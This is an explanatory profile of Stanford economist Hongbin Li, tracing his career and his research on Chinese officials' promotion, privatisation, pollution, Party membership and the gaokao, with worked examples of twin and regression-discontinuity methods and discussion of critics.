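# Hongbin Li: career and research of an economist of China

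## Who is Hongbin Li, and how did his career unfold?

Hongbin Li is an economist at Stanford University who studies how China's government, schools and labour market affect people's lives. He grew up in China, earned his doctorate at Stanford, taught for fifteen years in Hong Kong and Beijing, and then returned to Stanford. He is a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). From 2021 until sometime in 2026, he and the economist Scott Rozelle co-directed the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), which uses data to study the Chinese economy.

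Hongbin Li has spent most of his career on questions about China that are hard to answer from readily available statistics, such as whether a province's economic growth helped its leader win promotion, or how much attending a famous university adds to a graduate's pay. He has often had to collect the data himself. His February 2026 CV lists 76 journal articles, almost all about China. A few have reached well beyond economics. By his own count, more than 2,000 media outlets covered a 2013 paper on air pollution and life expectancy. *The Economist* named *The Highest Exam*, his book with Ruixue Jia and Claire Cousineau on China's college entrance exam, one of the best books of 2025.

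### From Jilin to Hong Kong

*Hongbin Li*, an interview by the journalist Evan Peng (2025) in the China Books Review, describes how Li grew up in a factory community in Jilin, in China's northeast, and earned a high score on the gaokao in 1989. The gaokao is the exam that determines whether a Chinese student can enter college, and which one. Li's score took him to China Agricultural University, where he finished a degree in finance in 1993.

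Li first studied factories and banks, and college admission became a steady subject of his research only around 2011. His publication list does not support tracing his whole career to that one exam, although he told Peng that Chinese society is "organized as many different tournaments", with school as the first.

Li received his doctorate in economics from Stanford in 2001. His earliest listed article, written with Rozelle and published in 2000, is about the privatisation of rural industry. Local governments in the Chinese countryside were selling off the thousands of small firms they owned, often to the managers who already ran them. Li and Rozelle studied whether the sales made the firms more efficient, and how the contracts worked when the seller knew less about the firm than the buyer did. Five of their nine joint articles appeared by 2007, and most of those five are about such sales.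 Li also wrote two papers with Loren Brandt, an economist at the University of Toronto, in 2003 and 2005, on how banks treated different kinds of borrowers and what part banks played in privatisation.

By then he was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which had hired him as an assistant professor in 2001. He became a tenured associate professor in 2006 and a full professor in 2007. In 2006 and 2007 he was also a founding co-director of the university's research institute for economics and finance.

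Li began two research partnerships in Hong Kong. He published seven articles with Li-An Zhou between 2005 and 2013, including a 2005 study of whether economic growth helped provincial leaders keep their posts and rise. Junsen Zhang became his most frequent co-author, with 18 joint articles, 16 of them published between 2005 and 2013. Most concern families, covering how many children people have, whom they marry and how schooling affects their pay. Because journals are slow, publication dates run a few years behind the research. When IZA, a research network for labour economists, made Li a fellow in April 2008, his work already fell into two areas. IZA's *Hongbin Li* describes them as the behaviour of governments, firms and banks in a changing economy, and the study of labour and population.

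### Tsinghua and the surveys

In 2007 Li moved to Beijing to join the School of Economics and Management at Tsinghua University, one of the two most prestigious universities in China. He stayed until 2016 and held the C.V. Starr Chair in economics.

Large-scale data collection set these years apart. Li founded Tsinghua's China Social and Economic Data Center and ran it as executive associate director. According to Stanford University's *Hongbin Li*, he started the Chinese College Student Survey in 2009, and in 2014 he and three colleagues at other institutions started the China Employer-Employee Survey, which covers both manufacturing firms and their workers. Much of his later research on colleges and factories relies on these two surveys.

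His co-authors changed with the subject of his research. He published all ten of his articles with Binzhen Wu between 2011 and 2023, mainly on college students, the labour market and household spending. Lingsheng Meng has worked with him the longest of his newer co-authors. In their first joint paper, published in 2006, they studied why Chinese entrepreneurs go into politics. By 2025 they had written 15 papers together, on subjects as varied as bank finance, missing girls and the gaokao English exam. Meng is now a senior research scholar at SCCEI.

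### The move to Stanford

Li returned to Stanford in 2015, while still on the Tsinghua faculty, as a visiting professor at what is now the King Center on Global Development, Stanford's center for research on poorer economies. He left Tsinghua in 2016. His visiting post ended in 2017, when he took charge of the King Center's China Program, which he led until 2021. He is a senior fellow at SIEPR and at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. He is also a professor "by courtesy" in the economics department, which means that the department is not his main home.

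The move reunited him with Rozelle, who was also at Stanford by then. The two had published a paper on rural students' access to college in 2015 and one on the skills of China's workforce in 2017. Wu was a co-author of both. In 2021, Li and Rozelle became the first co-directors of SCCEI.

SIEPR and the Freeman Spogli Institute formed the center together. In *Tracking China's Economic Path*, a policy brief from the center's early days, Li and Rozelle promised a "dispassionate, fact-based architecture" for people who have to deal with strained US-China relations. Li made the case more bluntly at an introductory event on 17 February 2021. He argued that China had the world's second-largest economy but the world knew far too little about how it worked, and that researchers needed both data and an understanding of the institutions behind it (SCCEI 2021).

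The center pays for research, brings in visiting scholars, runs seminars and conferences, and takes students to China. It also publishes a fortnightly digest of academic work for readers in government and business. According to SCCEI's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the center had a budget of $4.1 million in the 2024–25 academic year, a little over half from its endowment and the rest from gifts. About 77 percent of that supported core faculty and staff, while grants for faculty and student research came to $142,975. The report lists nine core staff, seven research scholars, seven postdoctoral researchers, and two dozen affiliated professors from across the university. The center held more than 60 events that year. Loren Brandt, who had written papers with Li on Chinese banks two decades earlier, was one of its visiting fellows.

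Li leads China Labor, Income and Population, one of the center's four current research programs. It began in early 2024, the second of the four to start, after Rozelle's much older Rural Education Action Program. SCCEI's *China Labor, Income and Population* describes the program's subject as the size and skills of the workforce, what people earn, and how technology and labour affect each other. The program also covers the institutions that sort Chinese workers, such as the gaokao and the hukou, the household registration that ties schooling, health care and other benefits to a place.

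Li's titles at the center have recently changed, so older biographies that call him its co-director are out of date. In early 2025 SCCEI listed him as co-director and holder of the James Liang Endowed Chair. In May 2026 SCCEI (2026) still listed him and Rozelle as faculty co-directors at its annual China conference, where Li moderated the first panel. By late November SCCEI described him as director of the labour program and a faculty affiliate, and no longer listed the co-directorship or the chair. Rozelle's entry changed similarly and now lists him as director of the Rural Education Action Program.

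Li has also taught an undergraduate course, "The Chinese Economy", since 2019. He and Rozelle taught it to more than 200 students in the winter of 2025. Since 2017 he has been a co-editor of the *Journal of Comparative Economics*, which covers how different economic systems and institutions work. He joined its editorial board in 2009 and had published six papers in it before becoming co-editor.

During his Stanford period, Li has also written with Ruixue Jia and Hong Cheng. Jia, an economist at the University of California San Diego, has written five articles with him since 2019, as well as the gaokao book. Cheng, of Wuhan University, worked with him on the employer survey and wrote three papers with him between 2019 and 2021, about robots, migrant workers' wages and state-owned firms.

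### How he works

In the interview with Peng, Li explained the usual way of estimating the return to education. In China, as in the United States, a college graduate earns around 40 percent more than someone with only a high school diploma, or about 10 percent for each of the four years of college. But people who go to college did better at school on average, and more of them come from families with money, so they would have earned some of that extra 40 percent even without college.

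Nearly everything Li studies involves a problem economists call selection. For example, people who join the Communist Party may have been unusually able or ambitious before they joined, and firms that buy robots may already have been doing well.

Comparing graduates' average earnings can badly misstate the benefit of attending an elite college, as an invented example shows. Suppose that graduates of elite colleges earn 10,000 yuan a month on average and graduates of ordinary colleges earn 7,000, but that the elite graduates, being stronger students, would have earned 9,000 if they had gone to ordinary colleges. The elite college then adds 1,000 yuan, and the other 2,000 of the gap is due to selection. Comparing the two averages would overstate the benefit threefold. In real data, researchers can't observe the 9,000, because nobody attends both colleges, so they have to find a stand-in for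 it.

A lottery would be the best way to measure such effects, since chance makes the winners and losers alike on average. Li worked with Rozelle and others on one such experiment, a 2011 study of whether an early promise of financial aid changed the college decisions of poor rural students. But researchers can't assign Party membership or places at Tsinghua by lottery, so Li has mostly used two other designs for questions like these.

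One is the twin comparison, which relies on identical twins sharing their genes and usually their upbringing. If one twin went to an elite college and the other to an ordinary one, the second twin's pay is a reasonable estimate of what the first would have earned after attending the ordinary college. In the invented example, the twin from the elite college might earn 9,800 yuan and the other 8,800. Inherited talent and the parents' connections raise both figures equally, so subtracting one from the other removes their effect and leaves 1,000 yuan. Luck can still differ between two twins, so a study needs many pairs to average it out.

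Li and his co-authors have used twins to study Party membership (2007), schooling (2012) and, most recently, happiness (2023). In the happiness study, written with Maoliang Ye and Junsen Zhang, doubling income raised happiness by 0.26 points on a four-point scale, according to the abstract in Stanford University's *Hongbin Li*. This is a large effect, equal to 0.37 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

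Still, twins can differ in ways that affect both their college and their pay. If one twin got into an elite college because of a steadier temperament, that temperament will also affect pay, and comparing the twins won't remove its effect. Errors in survey answers also distort twin comparisons more than ordinary survey results. Twins tend to have similar schooling, so one misremembered year can be as large as the whole difference between them. Researchers often ask each twin about the other as a check.

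The other design, regression discontinuity, needs a rule with a cutoff. Suppose the elite college in the invented example admits students who score 600 or more. Students who score 598 and 601 are much the same, since luck on the exam could account for the difference. If pay jumps at 600, the most likely cause is the college. But some students above the cutoff go elsewhere, and a few below it get in another way. Suppose 10 percent of students just below the cutoff and 60 percent of those just above it attend an elite college, and that average pay is 8,400 yuan below and 8,900 above. Crossing the cutoff raises average pay by 500 yuan, but it changes whether a student attends an elite college for only half of the students. Dividing 500 by one half gives the effect of attending the college, which is again 1,000 yuan.

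China has many cutoff rules of this kind, and the gaokao, with its single score, provides some of the clearest. Jia and Li used exam cutoffs in a 2021 paper on elite colleges and wages. The cutoff can also be geographic, as in the 2013 pollution paper, which compared places on either side of the Huai River. The method fails if people can manipulate which side of the cutoff they fall on, or if something else changes at the same point. Even when it works, the result holds only for cases close to the cutoff, so a student who cleared it by fifty points may gain more or less from an elite college than one who barely cleared it.

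## What has he found about how the Chinese state shapes careers and lives?

### Selling the township firms

Li's research on the Chinese state began with its sale of rural firms. In the 1990s rural industry produced nearly half of China's industrial output, and township governments, the lowest tier of administration, owned much of that industry. Li and Rozelle (2003), in *Privatizing Rural China*, surveyed 670 firms in Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two rich coastal provinces, and found that local governments had completely privatised more than half of their firms by 1999. Almost all went to insiders, usually the firms' own managers.

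Sales of this kind had a poor record in Russia and parts of Eastern Europe, where firms often did no better under their old managers. In rural China, some firms improved a great deal and others hardly changed. In *Insider Privatization with a Tail*, Li and Rozelle (2001) followed 168 firms from 1994 to 1997 to find out why. Governments owned 135 of them at the start and sold 88 of those. Thirty-two buyers paid at least the firm's book value, meaning its assets minus its debts. Thirty bought at a deep discount, and some managers paid nothing.

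The managers who had paid the most later worked 13 hours a week longer than those with the deepest discounts. This is odd, because money already spent shouldn't affect how hard anyone works. Li and Rozelle's explanation was that when the price was low, the government often kept a claim on future profits. They called this privatisation "with a tail", after a Chinese expression for unfinished business.

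An invented example shows why an official might sell on such terms. Suppose one manager expects to earn 100,000 yuan from his factory and another only 20,000, and the official can't tell which is which. She lets each manager choose between paying 50,000 yuan to keep all the profit and paying 5,000 to keep half. The manager of the good factory chooses the high price, which leaves him 50,000 yuan instead of 45,000. The manager of the poor one would lose money at that price, so he chooses the low one. The official learns from their choices which factory is more valuable and charges more for it. But the manager of the poor factory keeps only half of anything extra he earns, so he has less reason to work hard.

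Better firms may simply have sold for higher prices, so Li and Rozelle compared each firm with itself before and after the sale, which removes any lasting difference in quality between firms. The price still mattered. They also found that officials charged less when their township owned many firms, or when a firm sold its goods in many places, as one would expect if the officials knew little about the firms they were selling. After the sale, firms whose buyers had paid full value or more performed like firms that had always been private. Li and Rozelle could not distinguish the performance of heavily discounted firms from that of firms the government still owned.

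Bribery would produce much the same pattern. A manager who has bribed an official to get a factory cheaply may fear losing it, and so invest little in it. Li and Rozelle had no good measure of corruption and said they could not separate the two explanations. They had some direct evidence of tails from a follow-up survey in 2000, in which officials in 15 of 38 townships acknowledged having sold firms cheaply in the expectation of later payments. The published version, *Insider privatization with a tail* (Li and Rozelle, 2004), is built around the profit-sharing explanation, though bribery may still account for part of the effect.

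### Does growth win promotion?

China's central leadership appoints and removes the Party secretary and the governor of every province. Li's best-known early paper, *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou 2005), examines whether the leadership used that power to reward economic growth. The idea is that a provincial leader might work harder if his career depends on the result, as a township manager might if he keeps the proceeds.

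Li and Zhou assembled the career records of 254 provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and tracked each one year by year. A leader could move up (for example, to the Politburo or to a post as vice-premier or state councillor), stay at the same level, or reach the end of his career. They compared these outcomes with the growth of the province's economy and found that leaders of faster-growing provinces were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

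Average growth over a leader's whole time in office predicted what happened to his career better than growth in any single year. This fits the idea that the central government was judging performance, since luck affects an average less than one year's figure. Li and Zhou concluded that the government used its control over careers to get the economic results it wanted. In a companion paper published the same year, they and Ye Chen studied relative evaluation, which means judging a leader's growth figure against a benchmark instead of on its own.

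Other researchers took this up as the "promotion tournament", in which officials of the same rank compete on growth and the winners rise. It offered an explanation for why officials in a one-party state would work so hard to build up their local economies. Zhou himself set out the conditions for such a contest in 2007, and *Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence* (2015) lists them. Superiors must control appointments, and performance must be measurable and comparable across places. Officials must be able to influence their results, and it must be hard for them to collude.

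Tao Ran and three colleagues challenged these conditions in 2010. According to *Officials Promotion Tournament in China Theory and Evidence*, they argued that superiors' freedom over appointments had narrowed and that local officials padded their growth figures. They also noted that the central government sends some people to the provinces to gain experience. If it sends its rising stars to provinces that are already doing well, growth and promotion will go together even though neither causes the other. Tao's group re-estimated the relationship for 1980–1995 and for 1979–2002 and found no tournament in either period. The first period is nearly the same as the one Li and Zhou studied, so a later change in the system can't explain the disagreement.

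A different kind of challenge came from political science. In *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) built a biographical database of members of the Central Committee, the body of senior officials from which the top leadership comes. They studied each official's rank within the Party, using a statistical method designed for incomplete rankings because outsiders can observe rank only in part. They found no sign that strong growth brought higher rank at any Party congress since the start of the reforms. Ties to particular top leaders, education and the amount of revenue a province collected all mattered a good deal. The study doesn't directly repeat Li and Zhou's test, because rank in the Party is not the same as a move to a bigger job, but its findings are still hard to reconcile with a system that picks its leaders mainly for growth.

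Ruixue Jia, later Li's co-author on the gaokao, offered a way to reconcile the two sides in *Political Selection in China* (2015), written with Kudamatsu and Seim. They studied provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009, and counted a leader as connected if he had worked in the same branch of the Party or government at the same time as one of the few men at the very top. They found that growth helped the careers of connected leaders more than those of others. In a summary for VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, they wrote that neither good connections nor a good record was enough without the other.

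Their explanation is loyalty. A top leader who promotes an able subordinate risks creating a rival, and the working-paper version of *Political Selection in China* (2014) suggests that a shared past reduces this risk, so leaders can choose for competence among people they trust. If this is right, a study that combines connected and unconnected officials will find a weak or strong link between growth and promotion depending on who is in the sample, which could explain some of the conflicting results. But the period studied overlaps with Li and Zhou's by only three years, so the findings can't show what Beijing rewarded in the 1980s.

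All of this concerns provinces, but a separate literature covers prefectures, the level below, which are groups of counties usually centred on a city. There are several hundred prefectures, so researchers have far more careers to study. The economist Michael Wiebe collected data on prefecture leaders for his doctoral thesis, expecting to find a tournament. He found no correlation between growth and promotion, as he recounts in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He reports the same null result in *Essays in Chinese political economy*. He then reanalysed three published prefecture-level studies, none of them by Hongbin Li, using their own data. In *Michael Wiebe's Shortform*, he describes the evidence in the prefecture literature as "not robust".

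Wiebe's result is hard to reconcile with the view that growth matters more for promotion at lower levels of the hierarchy. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) had proposed this view in *Does Performance Matter*, arguing that rulers can safely reward competence in junior officials, who are no threat to them, while keeping the top jobs for the loyal. Wiebe's work does not address Li and Zhou's provincial data, but it weakens the broader claim that contests at every level of government drove China's boom, because that claim depends on contests in the prefectures too.

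### Officials and the one-child policy

Besides promoting growth, Chinese officials had to hold down births for more than three decades. In 2025, twenty years after his paper with Zhou, Li returned to officials' incentives in *Bureaucratic Incentives and Effectiveness of the One Child Policy in China*, a working paper with Lingsheng Meng, Grant Miller and Hanmo Yang that SCCEI lists among its labour program's publications. The title links how well the policy worked to what the officials enforcing it stood to gain.

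Birth control also shows a problem with rewarding officials for performance, since they often supply the figures themselves. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, a study of Chinese mayors by other economists, compares two measures of how well each mayor enforced the one-child policy. The mayors' own reports predicted who won promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The government may well have meant to reward good performance and ended up rewarding favorable reports. Tao's group had made a similar complaint about growth figures, and it applies to any study that relies on them, including Li and Zhou's.

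### What is Party membership worth?

Most Chinese Communist Party members never become provincial governors, but membership might still help them get a better job or higher pay. Members earn more on average, though the people who join might have earned more anyway.

In 2007, Li, Pak Wai Liu, Junsen Zhang and Ning Ma examined whether Communist Party membership raises earnings. They used a 2002 survey of twins in five Chinese cities, which let them compare identical twins when only one had joined the Party. Across the whole sample, members earned about 10 percent more than non-members with similar schooling and other characteristics, but within pairs of identical twins the difference was roughly zero.

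The simplest reading is that membership itself adds nothing to pay, and that the 10 percent reflects the ability and family background of the people who join. Li and his co-authors acknowledged that membership could instead raise a member's pay by 10 percent and give him contacts he uses to find his twin an equally good job. Both twins would then gain equally, and comparing their pay would not reveal the benefit. This is plausible because twins are close and favours in China often run through families. The study does rule out a large premium that goes to the member alone.

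### The Huai River and the cost of free heating

State decisions also affect people who have no dealings with officials. From the 1950s the Chinese government provided free or heavily subsidised winter heating in the north, mostly from coal-fired boilers. To save money, it provided none to cities south of a line along the Huai River and the Qinling mountains. Li first wrote about the policy in 2009 with Douglas Almond, Yuyu Chen and Michael Greenstone, and again in 2013 with Chen, Greenstone and Avraham Ebenstein.

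The 2013 paper uses the heating line as the cutoff in a regression discontinuity. Climate and diet change gradually from south to north, while the heating starts abruptly at the line. The hukou system helped the researchers because it made moving difficult, so most people breathed the air where they were registered.

Using data from the 1980s and 1990s, Li and his co-authors estimated that the air just north of the line held 55 percent more soot and dust. They also estimated that life expectancy there was about 5.5 years lower because of extra deaths from heart and lung diseases. This second estimate was rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.2 years. It implied that the 500 million people of northern China lost more than 2.5 billion years of life in total.

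In 2015 Gelman and Adam Zelizer argued that the figure depended too much on the choice of curve. To measure a jump at the river, researchers have to describe how life expectancy changes with distance from it, and any part of that pattern the curve misses can look like a jump. The 2013 paper used a cubic, a curve that can bend twice. With a straight line instead, the loss shrank to less than two years and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Nothing about pollution or health gives a reason to prefer the cubic. Gelman and Zelizer accepted that dirty air shortens lives but thought the evidence for this number was weak.

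Ebenstein and Greenstone produced a new estimate in 2017 with Maoyong Fan, Guojun He and Maigeng Zhou, but without Li. They used more recent death records, from 2004 to 2012, and a measure of smaller particles. Their main comparison used places near the river and fitted straight lines instead of one cubic curve for the whole country. The basic finding of 2013 held, but the estimated loss was 3.1 years, a little over half the earlier figure, with an interval from 1.3 to 4.9. The new estimate is the better one to quote because it is more precise and does not depend on a cubic, though it is not a simple correction of the earlier one, since the years and the pollutant differ.

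### Land reform and missing girls

Almond, Li and Shuang Zhang (2019) argued in *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* that land reform was more likely than the one-child policy to have caused the rise in the share of boys among Chinese newborns. After Mao's death in 1976, China broke up its collective farms and gave households the right to work their own plots. Rural incomes rose quickly, and in the same years the share of boys began to climb above its natural level. Most people blamed the one-child policy, which started at about the same time.

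They could separate the two because counties broke up their collectives in different years. They compared births before and after the reform in more than 1,000 counties, focusing on second children in families whose first child was a girl, since these parents had the most reason to make sure they had a son. After the reform, a second child in such a family was 5.5 percent more likely to be a boy, which doubled the rate of sex selection. The result held after the researchers accounted for the local timing of the one-child policy.

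Higher incomes led to fewer girls being born or surviving, and the effect was much stronger among better-educated mothers. Both findings are the opposite of what one would expect if poverty and ignorance were the cause. Many rural parents already wanted a son, who by custom would stay and support them in old age, and higher incomes made it easier to act on that wish. Better-educated mothers were probably better able to find out a child's sex before birth and to pay for an abortion.

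## What has he found about education and the gaokao?

The Chinese government also decides who gets into a good college, mainly through the gaokao. Li brought together much of his research on the exam and colleges in *The Highest Exam*, his 2025 book with Jia and Cousineau.

### One score and a ranked list of colleges

In the years Li's research covers, students took the gaokao in six subjects, worth up to 750 points in total, over two or three days in early June. Everyone took Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language, plus either three sciences or history, geography and politics. Jia and Li (2021), in *Just Above the Exam Cutoff Score*, explain that provinces wrote and marked their own exams, so scores are comparable only within the same province, year and track. Students learned their scores about two weeks later and had a few days to apply to up to five colleges.

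The government sorts China's more than 2,000 colleges into tiers. Roughly a hundred first-tier colleges, which Jia and Li call "elite", choose their students first, followed by provincial and local four-year colleges and then vocational ones. Each province sets a minimum score for the first tier. In 2018 colleges accepted 81 percent of the 9.7 million people who took the gaokao, but the top hundred accepted fewer than 5 percent. Elite colleges charge slightly lower fees than the rest, and hardly anyone drops out of either, so students compete almost entirely over admission.

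The central government also divides the places unevenly among the provinces. Li told Peng that it gives extra places to Beijing and Shanghai, and to ethnic minority regions such as Xinjiang and Tibet, to keep them loyal.

### The student survey

Official admission records show students' scores and colleges but not their later earnings. Li and colleagues designed the Chinese College Student Survey (CCSS) partly to fill that gap. They randomly selected 100 colleges from groups defined by region and tier, oversampling elite colleges, and then randomly selected students from each graduating class. Ninety colleges took part at least once between 2010 and 2015, and about 41,000 students answered.

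The students filled in an anonymous questionnaire in May or June, just before they graduated. It covered their gaokao score, major, class rank, use of time and best job offer, as well as their parents' schooling, income, occupation and Party membership.

Students reported this information themselves, and some of their answers were inaccurate. More than 46 percent placed themselves in the top fifth of their class and 5 percent in the bottom fifth. After a budget cut made participation voluntary in 2014, fewer than 20 colleges took part each year. Jia and Li reweighted the answers to match official admission records and found that dropping the last two years made little difference to the results. The survey still excludes people who did not attend college.

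### Schooling as a tournament

Jia and Li argue in the book that Chinese schooling is a "centralized, hierarchical tournament" meant mainly to select people and only secondarily to teach them. Elite middle schools take the best primary school students, and the top high schools take the best scorers from those middle schools. To get into Peking University or Tsinghua, a student practically has to attend one of the top tenth of high schools in the province. SCCEI's *The Highest Exam*, a synopsis of the book, reports that students spend 45 hours a week in class and 27 studying before college, and about half that in college. In a podcast interview on *The Highest Exam*, Jia told Kaiser Kuo (2026) that an exam meant for selection has to be hard because it must pick out the most intelligent and diligent students.

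Families put up with this because students who succeed get more than a salary. Government offices and state-owned enterprises offer secure work, often with subsidised housing, good health care and places in good schools. A big-city hukou may be the most valuable reward. Li gave Peng the example of a student from rural Gansu, a poor western province, who gets into Tsinghua and can then stay in Beijing with a local hukou. Nobody can buy or sell a hukou, so economists have no price for it. Li conceded that studies of pay, "including many of my own works", therefore understate what college is worth in China.

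The costs are high too. According to SCCEI, households spend an average of 17 percent of their income on education, with the poorest quarter spending 57 percent and the richest quarter 11 percent. SCCEI says the average is five times the global figure, but this comparison seems to mix two measures. Siyu Li (2026) explains in a review of the book, *The Highest Exam*, that the 17 percent covers only households with children in school. The international comparison used a broader sample, in which education made up 7.9 percent of total household spending.

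China's rulers have their own reasons to keep the exam, which supplies them with able officials and lets them decide what every student learns. Li also argues that it keeps the country stable, since even a small chance of success gives people a reason to try, and those who fail a transparent test tend to blame themselves instead of the government. He told Peng that parents would not trust an admissions officer's judgement in a country where many people pay bribes to doctors and teachers. These arguments are plausible, but the one about rulers is mostly inferred from who benefits. More data supports the argument that families are acting rationally, because researchers can at least measure what graduates earn.

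### How much does schooling pay?

In 2012 Li, Pak Wai Liu and Junsen Zhang used data on twins in Chinese cities to estimate how much schooling raises earnings. Across the whole sample, each extra year of schooling was associated with 8.4 percent higher earnings. When they compared identical twins with each other, the figure was 2.7 percent, or 3.8 percent after they corrected for errors in reported schooling. More than half of the 8.4 percent therefore seems to reflect ability and family background.

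Li and his co-authors traced the low average mainly to academic high school, which raised earnings little except by opening the way to college. College and vocational schooling both raised earnings substantially. This pattern is what one would expect if high school mostly prepares students for an exam. But the twins were surveyed in 2002, before most graduates of China's college expansion had started work, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a degree is worth today.

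Jia and Li asked whether it also matters which college a student attends. They used the first-tier cutoff in a regression discontinuity design, comparing 10,335 students who scored within 20 points of it on either side. About 4 percent of students just below the cutoff attended an elite college, compared with 19 percent of those at the cutoff. The jump is small because provinces set the cutoff low enough to qualify more students than there are places, so popular colleges end up requiring higher scores.

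Scoring just above the cutoff raised the chance of attending an elite college by 16 to 18 percentage points and first-job pay by about 5 to 10 percent. If the whole pay gain came from the roughly one in six students who attended an elite college because they cleared the cutoff, attending one raised their pay by 28 to 45 percent. Jia and Li also looked for a jump in elite college admission at the previous and following years' cutoffs and found none, as expected if the actual cutoff caused the increase.

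The smaller figure is safer because the larger one assumes that crossing the line affects pay only through elite admission. Jia and Li found that it also slightly changed students' majors and class rank. They argue that both changes would tend to lower pay, so the true return could be higher still. Only about half the students had reported a wage, though the share was nearly the same on both sides of the line. Jia and Li used some 300,000 job histories from a recruitment website to show that first wages predict later ones, but the survey did not follow these students past their first jobs.

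Li thinks an elite college raises the pay of students who barely got in because its name is a label they carry for life. An employer who sees the name may assume a high score, even if the graduate cleared the cutoff by one point. Useful friends or better teaching could also explain the higher pay. Students just above the cutoff had classmates with higher scores and better-connected parents than students just below it did. They did not clearly use their time differently or earn more certificates, but certificates may not capture better teaching. Comparing the two groups shows that the college matters for pay but can't separate these explanations.

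### Can an elite college change a person's place in society?

In *Elite College Education and Social Mobility in China*, Jia, Li and Meng (2025) combined a large survey of college graduates with a national household survey. They found that an elite education moves a person up by almost 20 percentiles in the income distribution but does not weaken the link between parents' and children's incomes. As an invented example, if an elite college lifts a rich family's child from the 60th percentile to the 80th and a poor family's child from the 45th to the 65th, both gain 20 percentiles, but the gap between them is still 15.

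Li presented an earlier version at Georgetown in 2021. The university's *Can Elite College Education Change One's Fate in China?* (2021) summarises his argument that poorer students are at a disadvantage because they score lower. Rich and poor students who scored above the cutoff had the same chance of elite admission. He also reported that family background affected a graduate's chances of entering an elite occupation or industry, while attending an elite college did not. This is in tension with the book's claim that elite colleges lead into a privileged class. The book also reports that elite colleges raise the likelihood of a state-sector job by 33 percent, and the two findings are compatible if many of those jobs are secure but ordinary.

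### Is elite admission fairer in China than in the United States?

Li told Peng that a child from the richest tenth of Chinese families is 2.5 times as likely to get into an elite college as one from the poorest tenth, and that the American ratio is 11 to 1. The published ratios, which use fifths of the income distribution instead of tenths, are 2.3 for China and 11.2 for the United States.

The American number almost certainly comes from *Income Segregation and Intergenerational Mobility Across Colleges in the United States* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2020), which matched tax records to college attendance for people born between 1980 and 1982. Its four most selective groups of colleges together give a ratio of exactly 11.2, but they enrol 13.6 percent of American college students, a much broader elite than China's top hundred. The two most selective groups, with 4.2 percent of students,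 give a ratio of about 15, so Li's comparison understates the American gap.

A bigger problem could exaggerate the gap between the two countries. Chetty and colleagues ranked all families, including those whose children never went to college. Li and his co-authors had a national household survey that would allow the same ranking in China, but Georgetown's summary limits their conclusion about mobility to people with a college degree. If the Chinese ratio also covers only graduates, it leaves out the many poor children who never graduated from college. The matching American ratio would then be the one among college students only, which is about 3.9. The United States would still be more unequal, but by a factor of less than two instead of nearly five.

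Li's explanation for the gap also needs qualification. He attributed it largely to "holistic" admissions, in which American colleges weigh essays and activities that cost money, though he also mentioned private schools and expensive school districts. Chetty and colleagues simulated admitting students so that those with the same test scores attended each college at the same rate, whatever their parents earned. The ratio for the four groups fell from 11.2 to about 7.2, so most of the American gap would remain even if the rich had no advantage in application and admission.

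### Who gains from an objective test?

In 2024 Li, Meng, Kai Mu and Shaoda Wang found that adding an English listening section to the gaokao disadvantaged rural students, whose schools often had few good English teachers and little equipment. They used records of 16 million applicants from 1999 to 2003. Provinces added the section in different years, so the researchers could compare the gap between rural and urban students before and after. The gap in college access grew by 30 percent, and they estimated that more than 54,000 rural students lost places to urban ones.

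This result qualifies the finding that the cutoff treats rich and poor alike, which holds only for students who already have their scores.

### Why do high scorers start fewer firms?

If the gaokao picks out able people, what they do next matters for the whole economy. In *Entrepreneurial Reluctance*, Bai, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied who had founded a firm by their mid-thirties. According to an earlier version of the paper (2022), they linked the admission records of 1.8 million people to China's complete register of firms. Among people from the same college background, those with higher scores were less likely to start a firm, but the firms they did start did better.

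Bai and colleagues think high scorers avoid business because they have better alternatives. Lack of ability doesn't seem to be the reason. SCCEI's *Startups or the State* summarises the evidence that high scorers earn higher wages as employees and lean towards state jobs, partly for the chance of a local hukou. The pattern is stronger in cities with larger state sectors.

The study measures a correlation, though, which may have another explanation. A student who scores well above her college classmates may have applied cautiously, choosing a safer college than she could have entered, and the same caution might keep her from starting a firm. A person's talent is also not necessarily wasted if she takes a government job instead of founding a company, since capable administration is valuable too.

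### Education and growth

*Human Capital and China's Future Growth* (2017), which Li wrote with Prashant Loyalka, Rozelle and Binzhen Wu, concerns the skills of the whole workforce. They described how the hukou had split the labour force in two, with rural children getting less schooling and worse schools. Cheap labour had driven much of China's earlier growth, but rising factory wages were ending that period. They compared education and output across countries and concluded that growth of about 3 percent a year over the next two decades was more plausible than the 7 percent the government seemed to want. Official growth was still around 5 percent in 2023 and 2024, but the forecast has more than ten years to run.

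The book credits education with roughly a third of China's growth in recent decades, which seems to conflict with its claim that students learn little in college. Economists usually make such estimates by assuming that educated workers earn more because they produce more. If part of that extra pay only rewards a credential, the estimate is too high. Both claims can still be largely true. Average schooling among adults over 25 rose from four years to nine, according to SCCEI, and much of that increase was well below college level, where children learn to read and do arithmetic.

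The college expansion also affected the United States. Chinese colleges admitted 1.1 million students in 1998 and 7.9 million in 2018. In a 2025 working paper, Li, Jia, Gaurav Khanna and a fourth author used China's admissions quotas to separate the effect of this growth from other reasons for studying abroad. They found that every 100 additional college graduates in China led to 3.6 more Chinese graduate students in the United States. American universities opened new master's programmes in response, and the number of American students in such programmes also rose. Towns around the universities gained jobs.

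### What reviewers have objected to

Kenneth Wong broadly admires the book but doubts that the system is as centralized as Jia and Li suggest. In HKU's *Commentary on "The Highest Exam"* (2026), he notes that exam questions differ between provinces and that universities have a say in how they divide their places. Jia and Li's 2021 paper supports him on the first point. Li, describing the system to Peng, stresses what Beijing controls, including the curriculum and the admission quotas. Both accounts can be right, but "centralized" then describes who has the final say better than how the exam works from day to day.

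Wong also asks whether anyone can separate the effects of the gaokao from those of the hukou, since each affects the value of the other. The cutoff study avoids part of this problem by comparing students within the same province. But it can't show what the exam would be worth if China had no hukou, and Li's claim that a city hukou is among the exam's main rewards makes Wong's question harder to answer.

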